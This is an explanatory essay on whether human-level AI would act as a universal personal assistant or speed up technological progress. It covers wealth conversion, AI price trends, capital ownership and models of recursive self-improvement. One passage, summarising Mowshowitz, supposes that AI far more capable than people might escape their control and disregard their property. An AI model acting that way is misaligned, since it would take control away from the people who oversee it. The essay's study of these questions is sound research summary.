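# Would general AI be a personal assistant for everyone or the start of rapid technological progress?

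## The question and its terms

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. It is also called general AI when the emphasis is on the breadth of what it can do. People who expect such systems disagree about what would follow. Some expect everyone to get the kind of expert help that only the very rich can buy today, while technology keeps advancing at about its usual pace. Others expect the cheap expertise to go into research, first on AI and then on other technologies, making both advance several times faster. Which of these happens would affect how much time governments, firms and households have to adjust.

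### What money could do about a rare cancer

In November 2022 doctors found a six-centimetre tumour growing out of one of Sid Sijbrandij's vertebrae. It was an osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that is rare in adults. Sijbrandij was 43, a billionaire, and chief executive of GitLab, the software company he had co-founded. Surgery, radiation, chemotherapy and an experimental drug from a start-up he had invested in put the cancer into remission, but it came back in 2024. His oncologist had nothing more to recommend, and no clinical trial fitted his case.

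Sijbrandij writes in *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care* (2026) that he then gave up the chief executive's job and recruited a panel of oncologists, a separate board of scientific advisers and a full-time manager for his care. *Going Founder Mode On Cancer*, a profile by the investor Elliot Hershberg in The Century of Biology, also lists private medical services and computational biologists with graduate degrees. Analysis of the tumour showed unusually high levels of a protein called FAP. One of the medical services had meanwhile found an experimental drug in Germany that carries radiation to cells with that protein. Sijbrandij flew there and took it twice, and the tumour shrank enough for surgeons to remove most of it. A hospital team in Houston also made him a vaccine matched to the mutations in his cancer, six months after the first conversation about it.

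By August 2026, tests had found no trace of Sijbrandij's disease for more than a year. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence about what worked, because he took several treatments at once and neither he nor his doctors can tell which of them did. He does not call himself cured. OpenAI's *How Sid Sijbrandij used ChatGPT to move faster than cancer*, a promotional account of how he used the company's chatbot on his medical data, credits the process with saving his life, but Sijbrandij attributes part of the outcome to luck and his unusual resources.

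Paying other people to do skilled work on one's behalf, as he did, can be called wealth conversion. The term is not established, but the practice is familiar. A rich litigant hires a team of lawyers, and a rich company hires engineers and researchers. Most people with the same illness or the same lawsuit get a few hours from an expert who has many other people to help.

Money did not remove every obstacle. Hospitals resisted handing over samples of his own tumour, since many had no procedure for it and worried about liability. The American drug regulator accepted each of his five applications to use an unapproved medicine within 48 hours, but approval from the hospitals' review boards was harder to get because a single member could block a treatment. Such a step is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole process because it does not speed up when the rest of the work does. Even if an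 AI system had done all of the biologists' analysis overnight, he would still have had to wait for the board to meet.

Much of the work in this case applied existing knowledge to one man, as when his advisers matched a test result to an existing drug. Some of it was research. His team is looking for a molecule that attaches to another protein on his tumour cells, a target so rare that he knows of no drug company pursuing it, and he expects some of the molecules and manufacturing methods developed for him to help other patients. Cheap AI could multiply either kind of work, and the disagreement about general AI is largely about which kind it would multiply.

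Hershberg imagines what the first might look like in ten or twenty years. A patient pays $1,499 for an initial work-up, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) order the tests, and one of them produces "a PhD's worth of analysis in a matter of hours". The whole treatment costs $175,000, compared with about $250,000 for a similar patient previously. Even with the expert analysis nearly free, the bill falls by only about 30 per cent, because drugs, imaging and radiotherapy still cost money.

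### An assistant for everyone

In the assistant outcome, human-level AI mostly helps people and firms do what they already do, and technology advances at about its usual pace. The best-known case for using AI this way is Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short essay that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published in July 2025. (Superintelligence is AI well beyond human ability.) Zuckerberg accepts that AI may produce great abundance, but he thinks a system that helps each person pursue their own goals will probably mean more to people's lives. He contrasts this with a plan he attributes to others in the industry, in which a central superintelligence automates all valuable work and people live on a share of its output. As a historical parallel, he cites farming, which occupied 90 per cent of people two centuries ago. As machines took over the work, people moved to other pursuits.

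He returned to the subject a year later in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), where his vision comes close to wealth conversion for all. He promises everyone an agent that works around the clock on their health, career and finances, and a tutor with the patience and knowledge that only some parents can now pay for. In one of his thought experiments, he imagines a superintelligent lawyer who works for a single client, which would unfairly help that client against opponents who were in the right. If everybody had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would become fairer and more efficient than it is today.

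The example works because a good part of what a litigant pays for is an advantage over the other side, which disappears once both sides have the same help. Courts might improve a great deal in this way without any technology advancing faster. Medicine is different because one patient can recover without putting another at a disadvantage. Equal access to a model also would not mean equal use of it. Meta plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy more of it than a poor one. The company also hopes to sell the assistants it describes, which is a reason to treat the essays as a statement of intent rather than a forecast.

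The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have no such product to sell, also expect slow change, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to rearrange their work around a new tool.

### A century of progress in a decade

In the acceleration outcome, AI does so much research that AI itself, and then other technologies, advance several times faster than before. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Good called the strong form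 of this loop an "intelligence explosion", a term now generally used for a loop in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. In the weaker form, progress need not keep speeding up, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the fullest recent account of what would come of AI able to stand in for human researchers. It argues that such AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years. To convey the scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's events compressed into the decade after 1925. In this version, the first non-stop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, the first Moon landing in mid-1929, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Cuban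 missile crisis.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their argument from growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and models of a given ability become about ten times as efficient to run. Together, these allow the number of AI workers at that ability to grow 25-fold a year. Suppose AI systems one day match the research effort of all human researchers, so that each group contributes one unit. If the two simply add up, the total would rise from 2 units to about 26 in the following year, a thirteenfold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25-fold as a low estimate for that stage, because companies could also use the gains to make each AI researcher cleverer.

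How much a thirteenfold rise in research effort speeds up progress depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. If a one per cent rise in effort speeds up progress by half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5, and a thirteenfold rise speeds up progress about 3.6 times (the square root of 13). With an elasticity of 0.2, progress speeds up only about 1.7 times. One more year of 25-fold growth would take effort to roughly 300 times its starting level, and then even the lower elasticity would give a threefold speed-up. These elasticities are illustrations, not estimates, but they show that the speed-up depends heavily on what extra research yields and how long the growth lasts. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to slow somewhat over the coming decade, as the largest training runs approach limits on electricity and chips.

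They also expect the speed-up to be greatest in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make progress by reasoning and simulation. It would be smaller in particle physics and drug development because experiments there are slow or expensive. If they are right, a patient in Sijbrandij's position would get the analysis and the candidate drugs long before the evidence that the drugs work.

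### One model, many uses

The two camps overlap. Zuckerberg is "extremely optimistic" that superintelligence will speed up progress, and his first essay opens with the claim that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves slowly. In his second, he says superintelligence's greatest contribution will be invention rather than automation. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a successful acceleration could give everyone a standard of living that today's billionaires would envy. Zuckerberg disagrees with the rest of the industry mainly about who directs the machines. On the speed of technological change, he is closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse than to Narayanan and Kapoor.

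The outcomes can also occur together, because the same model can plan a holiday and run an experiment. Its use depends on who pays for compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. In a 2026 essay, Zuckerberg gives the scarcity of compute as a reason for optimism about jobs. He argues that compute will be finite however clever AI becomes, and that it would be wasteful to spend it on automating existing work if people can use it to invent very valuable things. By the same reasoning, compute will tend to go to research where research pays better than household help, even if everyone has an assistant.

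In June 2023, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023), about the researcher Tom Davidson's model of how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. The comments included an early exchange on this point. One reader quoted a prediction that everyone would suddenly have "a super-smart personal assistant" and doubted that it would change much, because people had carried the knowledge of humanity in their pockets for more than 15 years and life had gone on much as before. The comparison is fair for an assistant that only answers questions, though it is weaker for one that does the work, since a search engine could find Sijbrandij a paper on FAP but could not analyse his tumour.

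Another reader asked where the labour would go. During the dot-com boom, most of the effort went into selling things over the internet and little into improving the internet itself, so perhaps 90 per cent of human-level AI systems would work on share trading, medical research, fusion, defence and other profitable things, and few on improving AI. A hundred million AI workers, though a large number for one field, would be a modest number across the world economy. But the remaining tenth would still be ten million, more people than any company employs. Compute that isn't used to improve AI could also speed up other technologies, through medical and fusion research for example. A third commenter thought the headcount misleading, because AI researchers would need compute for their experiments as well as to run, which would cut the number who could usefully work at once by several factors of ten.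 None of the three offered data, but together they identified the quantities that matter: the share of compute that goes to research, the amount left over for experiments, and the return on both.

Two further measures help distinguish the outcomes. Uplift is how much more a person or team achieves with AI than without it. Meta claims uplift when it reports that its engineers build new apps in a fraction of the time they once took, but the size of the effect is hard to know without a comparison group. A capabilities index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, so that models released years apart can be plotted on the same chart. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the AI company Anthropic has its own version. High uplift with a steady trend on the index would fit the assistant outcome. If AI were speeding up its own development, the trend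 should eventually bend upwards, although a company could also cause that by spending more on compute.

As of autumn 2026, the strongest systems write working software, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision and contribute to scientific research. In 2023 a reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that ChatGPT could not arrange meetings or trips without close supervision. Three years later, Zuckerberg describes an agent that plans a recipe for his daughter each weekend and orders the ingredients, while researchers at his company use AI to generate new crystal structures for the lenses of the company's glasses. The people who build and study such systems disagree about whether they already qualify as general AI, partly because they disagree about how reliable the systems are and partly because they disagree about how much of human work a system must cover to qualify.

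## What wealth buys and whether cheap AI replaces it

Buying expert work takes five steps: finding experts, telling the good ones from the bad, directing them, paying for their time, and obtaining the materials and permissions their plans require. With his money, Sijbrandij got through the first four more easily than the last. Human-level AI would make some of these steps nearly free and leave others about as slow and expensive as they are now.

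### Finding and hiring experts

The best people are hard to hire, even with a lot of money. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge, to which Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, gives the example of two rocket companies. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX started. The two companies now employ similar numbers of people, but SpaceX is far ahead. According to the essay, such failures happen because talent is scarce, people who lack it in a field struggle to recognise it in others, and those who have it often care more about their own project than about a salary.

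The rocket companies are a weak example. Readers objected that SpaceX had investors, development contracts and paying customers, so it was never clearly the poorer of the two. But anyone who has tried to choose a surgeon or a software engineer will recognise the difficulty.

AI would ease it considerably. Once a model has proved to be an excellent researcher, its developer can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and everyone who can pay gets the same researcher. The copies have no projects of their own to protect. An investor could fund hundreds of start-ups run by AI without finding a single founder. The essay concludes that money would buy results more effectively than ever, while people who start out with talent and no money would lose the one thing they have to sell. Capital (the buildings, machines and software used in production, and the money that buys them) would matter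 more after human-level AI than it does today.

Copying also takes an advantage away from the rich, though. A billionaire can now hire a surgeon whom nobody else can afford. If every copy of a model is equally good, the billionaire can only buy more copies, and whether that helps depends on the task. Start-ups already sometimes beat large companies that have more money and more clever employees, and a company with bad priorities would not obviously improve by hiring a million AI workers to pursue them.

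### Telling good advice from bad

In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, the former data scientist John Wentworth (2020) describes how Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, the same year that a dairy farmer immunised his wife and children with cowpox. The king could easily have paid for the same treatment. But thousands of healers claimed they could protect people against smallpox, and he had no way to tell which of them was right.

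Wentworth explains the general point with a chemical reaction. Making ammonia takes three molecules of hydrogen for every molecule of nitrogen, so a factory with tons of nitrogen and a few grams of hydrogen will produce only a few grams of ammonia. He thinks that above an income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, money is like the nitrogen and knowledge is like the hydrogen. If he knew exactly which experiments would lead to a cure for cancer, he thinks he could probably get them done on that income.

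Wentworth expects regulatory approval to follow easily once people know how to cure a disease, because the cure would be so profitable. This seems too optimistic, since Sijbrandij knew which drugs he wanted and still ran into trouble with the hospitals. One of Wentworth's readers separated a strong claim, that knowledge is the main or only bottleneck for the rich, from a weak one, that whatever money cannot buy may become the bottleneck. Sijbrandij's case fits the weak claim better.

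An AI adviser could have explained why most of the remedies on offer were worthless. But the evidence for cowpox in 1774 was the experience of a few country people, and even a very clever adviser could not have been sure from that alone that it prevented smallpox. To save the king, the adviser would have had to propose a trial in which volunteers were infected with cowpox and then exposed to people with smallpox, and the king would have had to order it before he fell ill.

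AI removes the problem of judging experts where answers are easy to check. For example, a buyer can test a program without knowing whether the programmer was any good. In medicine or economic policy, the result may take years to appear and have several possible causes, so the buyer has to trust someone. With AI, the choice among thousands of experts becomes a choice among a few models, which is easier because millions of people use the same model and can compare their experiences. But an error in the model reaches every customer, and a second opinion from another copy will probably repeat it.

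Even specialists find it hard to say how good a model is. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 4,605 test scores for 782 models into a single scale of capability, then examined the ten tests that hold the scale together. Six of the nine that Zhu could check showed a pattern consistent with their questions having leaked into the models' training data. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them so much that the estimated fall in AI prices shrank by more than half under two of Zhu's three methods. A buyer can therefore find out fairly easily which model is better, but will find it much harder to know how much extra to pay for it.

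Someone also has to direct the work. AI agents can divide up a project, check one another's results and report back, which is much of a manager's job. But someone still has to tell them what the customer wants, and in trials, people with access to a capable model have often failed to use its good advice. A rich customer can pay someone else to handle the AI.

### Twenty dollars and ten million

Suppose one person spends $20 a month on AI and another spends $10 million a month. Both buy the same kind of task, such as reading a tenancy agreement and drafting a letter to the landlord, and each task costs $2. The first person can afford 10 tasks and the second 5 million. If the price then falls tenfold, to 20 cents, they can afford 100 and 50 million. Each of them can buy ten times as much as before, and the second person can still buy 500,000 times as much as the first. The price (p) makes no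 difference to this ratio because it cancels out:

($10,000,000 ÷ p) ÷ ($20 ÷ p) = 500,000

The two will not always pay the same price. Large customers can often negotiate discounts, and a 30 per cent discount would raise the ratio to about 714,000. A free version for everyone would lower the ratio.

The ratio is a poor measure of how well each of them lives, because people need only so much expert help, such as writing letters to landlords. We assume that 50 tasks a month would cover everything a household wants from an expert.

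| | $20 a month | $10 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks affordable at $2 each | 10 | 5 million |
| Tasks affordable at 20 cents each | 100 | 50 million |
| Share of the household's 50 tasks covered at $2 | 20% | 100% |
| Share of the household's 50 tasks covered at 20 cents | 100% | 100% |

The need for a will or a diagnosis is of this kind. A person needs only one sound will, and a patient with the right diagnosis gains nothing from more copies of it. For such needs, the tenfold price cut completely closes the gap between rich and poor, even though the rich can still buy the same multiple of what the poor can.

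The result of a contest depends on how much each side spends relative to the other. Economists often use a simple model in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A tenant who spends $20 on a lawsuit against a landlord who spends $180 has a 10 per cent chance. If legal work becomes ten times cheaper, both sides get ten times as much for the same money, and the tenant's chance is still 10 per cent. In real courts, though, a simple case can absorb only so much argument, and once both sides have reached that point the facts should decide it. Zuckerberg's vision of fairer courts relies on such a limit. The limit is plausible for a dispute about a deposit, but less so for a patent case with millions of documents, where the richer side could keep finding uses for more AI.

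Bidding for scarce things has no such limit. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel imagine the super-rich of an automated future bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Cheap expertise does not create a second one. Political campaigns compete for a fixed number of votes, so if AI makes messages cheaper for all parties, the party with the most money still sends the most.

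Investment is partly a need and partly a contest. Trammell and Patel expect that people with the same budget for investment advice will eventually all get equally good advice from AI. But the same advice takes a smaller share of a larger fund. If the best advice costs $10,000 a year, it would use up a $10,000 fund but only 0.001% of a $1 billion fund.

### How fast prices fall

Prices have at times fallen about as fast as in the example. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it cost to run AI models on three standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. The tests covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and fixing software bugs. The cost was the number of tokens each model used (the word fragments providers charge for) multiplied by the lowest price on offer. Among the models that gave the best value, the cost of reaching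 a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. The estimate for the software test rests on only 13 data points, and its margin of error is wide enough to include no fall at all.

By contrast, the cost of running whichever model was best rose between three- and eighteenfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. If computing for AI becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times more. They cite an extreme case from late 2024, when OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per test.

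The two trends affect the person with $20 a month very differently. If they are content with today's quality and its price falls fivefold a year, in three years their $20 will buy what $2,500 buys now. At five- to tenfold a year, it would take about six to eight years for $20 to buy what the other person's $10 million buys today, if the trend lasted that long. If they instead insist on the best model, and its cost per task starts at $2 and triples every year, their $20 will buy three tasks a month after one year, one after two years and none after three.

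More recent data suggest that prices are falling more slowly. Zhu tracked the list prices of models from January 2025 to July 2026 and estimates that the price per token, at a constant level of capability, fell by about 40 per cent a year, with an error range of 10 to 59 per cent. The list prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year, and the rest of the decline came from new models that could do more at a similar price. There was no clear decline in the first seven months of 2026. At 40 per cent a year, a tenfold price cut takes four and a half years, compared with 12 to 17 months at the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found.

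Part of this difference arises because Gundlach and colleagues looked at the cheapest ways to reach a score, while Zhu looked at the whole market. But Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and that price fell by only 37 to 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. The two studies cover overlapping but different periods, so the decline in prices may have slowed.

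Customers care more about finished tasks than tokens, and a model that thinks for longer can cost less per token but more per task. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task has fallen at constant quality. This is weak evidence that prices stood still, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in a dataset from Emberson and Roodman. They estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, and Zhu does not claim to have refuted them. It is safest to assume that AI work of a given quality will keep getting cheaper, but not necessarily tenfold every year.

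### Who gets the strongest models

Gundlach and colleagues observe that many consumers can use the best available models, but warn that if the cost of running them keeps rising, only people and organisations with large budgets may have access. Models that anyone can download and run would reduce this effect. In November 2025, such models gave the best value at low and medium cost on the science questions, but models that only their developers could run got most of the top scores.

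A customer with $20 a month to spend might therefore always have a good assistant but seldom the best one. This hardly matters for drafting a will, but it could decide a lawsuit or a takeover battle, because the other side may have a better model and be able to use it more.

Price is only one way to ration a model. A developer can also keep its strongest system for its own staff, or offer riskier abilities only to a few customers it trusts. Someone with $10 million who isn't one of them can no more buy access to these than someone with $20, so the advantage goes to the developer and the customers it has chosen.

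### Owning the machines

AI helps least with the last step, buying materials and permissions, so Hershberg's imagined cancer patient still pays most of the old bill. As expertise gets cheaper, laboratories, machines, energy and land make up more of the cost of any project, which benefits their owners. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines could do all the work, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when the change came, or to the heirs who saved most and invested best, unless governments taxed capital heavily and across borders.

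Their argument depends on how easily machines can replace workers. At present, production needs both. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when owners accumulate more machines, each machine earns less and wages rise. Economists measure how easily machines replace workers with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their machines per worker when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to machines.

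Suppose that capital earns 30 per cent of national income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the earnings of each machine relative to wages fall to a quarter of their former level, and capital's share of income drops to about 18 per cent. If the elasticity is 2, those relative earnings fall only to about 71 per cent of their former level, and capital's share rises to about 38 per cent. Accumulation by the rich therefore reduces capital's share of income when the elasticity is below one and increases it when the elasticity is above one.

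Most studies find an elasticity below one, so Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to claim that, in the past, inequality tended to grow without end as the rich accumulated capital. But they expect AI to push the elasticity above one. Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for American wealth and probably more than 0.9 for the ownership of public shares. The rich also save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to give low-wage workers modern equipment.

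In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replied that capital's share of income can rise and still be far from 100 per cent. To reach 100 per cent, either workers would have to become worthless at everything, or machines would have to keep multiplying for ever while still earning enough to satisfy investors. He doubts the second because fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year. At that rate, an investor who wants a 4 per cent return on $100,000 worth of chips must earn about $34,000 from them in the first year. Such earnings become harder to get as machines become plentiful, and capital's share might settle at 60 or 70 per cent. Albrecht adds that as long as labour still contributes to production, a tax on capital hurts workers too, because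 less investment leaves each of them with less equipment.

Alexander's earlier reply to the No Set Gauge essay gives eight reasons to doubt a similar prediction, that fortunes made before human-level AI would last forever. Some are as remote as the settlement of the galaxy. The rich may have many children and divide their wealth. Ordinary savers might also do well. For example, someone who saves half of a $50,000 basic income in a year when investments grow a thousandfold would have $25 million. The reason he finds "pretty likely" is taxation. Voters tolerate billionaires partly because they expect capitalism to produce growth, and they may be less tolerant of immortal billionaires who no longer do anything useful.

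This assumes that voters keep their power, which the No Set Gauge essay doubts. Modern states educated their citizens and gave them freedom partly because they needed skilled workers, who could also go on strike. A government whose economy and army run on machines needs its citizens much less. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive if people plan for it, but they admit that capital would be hard to tax. If investments return 100 per cent a year, an owner with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new money into the one with lower taxes will have twice as much there within a year.

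Other critics ask whether the inequality would matter. Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if AI can do every job, everyone can have everything those jobs produce. He also expects people to keep paying for human company and human art because they come from a person. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but rejects several of them. He sees no reason to expect people to stay in control of AI far more capable than they are, or to expect the AI to respect their property. If people did stay in control, he would happily let others own galaxies in return for a long and comfortable life.

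Thompson and Mowshowitz have the better argument about needs, since a society that rich could give everyone a doctor and a lawyer at very little cost. Their argument is weaker for contests, and Mowshowitz concedes that great wealth soon turns into power. The same gap appears in Alexander's later essay on Astral Codex Ten, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks lasting rule by a few owners is unlikely, an outcome somewhere between extinction and plenty for all, and that even then a little charity from the owners would make everyone else rich. People living on that charity might be very comfortable, but they would still depend on the owners' goodwill.

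The distinction between needs and contests also affects how much cheap expertise goes into research. A household that has covered its 50 tasks has little use for another hundred. Someone with $10 million a month covers their own needs almost at once and must find other uses for the rest. If they spend it on lawsuits and bidding wars, the two sides' AI systems largely cancel each other out and technology advances little. But a rich buyer may also want something that does not exist yet, as Sijbrandij did when he ran out of treatments and began paying for new molecules. AI companies, whose researchers already spend heavily on agents, have an even stronger reason to buy research, because it improves the AI they sell.

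## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Recursive self-improvement speeds up if the amount of research AI can do grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster. Economists wrote equations for this relationship to describe human research, and several groups have since applied them to AI.

### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. A training method that lets the same chips do twice as much work doubles S. Let R be the research effort, for example the number of researchers. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model of technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, it reads:

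growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k sets the starting pace. The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort. Researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is usually below 1. Doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast if λ = 0.6, and about 1.3 times as fast if λ = 0.35.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 30 per cent if R stays the same. This is why steady progress has needed ever more researchers. If λ is 0.6, a company needs 78 per cent more researchers for every doubling of S to maintain the same growth rate.

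Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles as well. Putting S in the place of R gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as S rises. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r exceeds 1. The table shows one case with r above 1 and one with r below 1. In both, the first doubling takes six months.

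| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 17 months |
| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3 years 9 months | 8 years 4 months |

At a constant pace, ten doublings would take five years. In the first column, the doubling times shrink enough that infinitely many doublings would take only about seven and a half years. The equation therefore implies infinitely good software by then. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this literally. He takes the infinity to mean that some limit missing from the equation must take effect before that date, though perhaps only after enormous progress.

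The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but much also depends on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this point in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months. The chips used to train a large model can then run a very large number of copies of it, so Eth and Davidson think the switch to AI researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

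Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, yet software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They guess that this is roughly what better software, better chips and higher spending together deliver in a year now. With r at 3, the second doubling takes 19 days and the fifth less than 5. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, compared with 11 per cent in the table, because they set λ to 1, which ignores duplicated work. For the same r, a higher λ makes both the speeding up and the slowing down more abrupt.

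### Estimates of r

Another way to estimate r is from past research by people. It is roughly the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. If the first doubling of software takes two papers and the second takes six, the work has tripled while the number of researchers has only doubled, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes three papers, the work has grown only 1.5 times, so progress speeds up.

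Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software. In image recognition, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this fall with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and reached a central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It found 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

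AI systems that do research will most likely be built on language models. Eth and Davidson could cite only a preliminary internal analysis from Epoch for these models, which suggested that r was at least as high as for image recognition. They raised their estimate for two reasons. Improvements made after training, such as better tools and instructions, multiply the gains from training, and new abilities matter more than doing old tasks more efficiently. They thought each factor might double r, and their best guess was between about 1 and 4.

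This guess covers a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that Epoch credits to them may have come from the extra chips, which let them run more and larger experiments. To account for this, Eth and Davidson lower their range to between about 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed. They consider an explosion driven by software alone "at least decently likely".

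The evidence from image recognition and chess is real but only distantly relevant, and the larger adjustments are judgments. A reader on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint about a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The reader wrote that half of the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five employees of AI companies to guess, and that the formal presentation could make people forget this. A range from 0.5 to 2 is compatible with both columns of the table above, so the estimates do not show which one AI would follow.

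### When people or computing power run short

R keeps pace with S only if AI can do all of the research. While some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and L human researchers do the others, then research capacity cannot exceed the following, however much computing power the company has:

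L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below 1 when extra work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and σ is close to 0, the ceiling on output is 10 times what people could achieve alone, because they can all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times. When AI can do 99 per cent of the tasks, the ceiling rises to 100 times for σ close to 0 and 10,000 times for σ of 0.5. Automating the last few tasks therefore matters far more than automating the first few, and a company could see modest gains for a long time before large ones.

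Computing power can be a bottleneck even with no people involved, because AI researchers need it for their experiments too. A standard way to combine compute and labour, with K for experimental compute and L now standing for the amount of labour by people or AI, is:

R = [½ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon add little without more compute. The table shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers grows but compute stays fixed, assuming equal weights on labour and compute.

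| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure this elasticity at leading AI companies. They looked at how the mix of researchers and compute changed as their relative price changed. In their baseline model, researchers and compute are strong substitutes, which would allow a software explosion without more chips. In their alternative model, the two are strong complements, with σ at about 0, so a hundred times as many researchers would achieve almost nothing extra.

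Both results come from the same companies. They conflict because the baseline counts all research compute, while the alternative adjusts for the growing size of frontier experiments. Suppose compute gets cheaper and a company buys ten times as much per researcher. Under the baseline, it seems to be replacing people with chips. But if its largest models have also become ten times as big, each researcher can run the same number of full-scale experiments as before, so under the alternative the company seems to need a fixed number of experiments per researcher.

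The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as the result is clear. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments every year. In that case K grows along with S, and their being complements limits progress much less.

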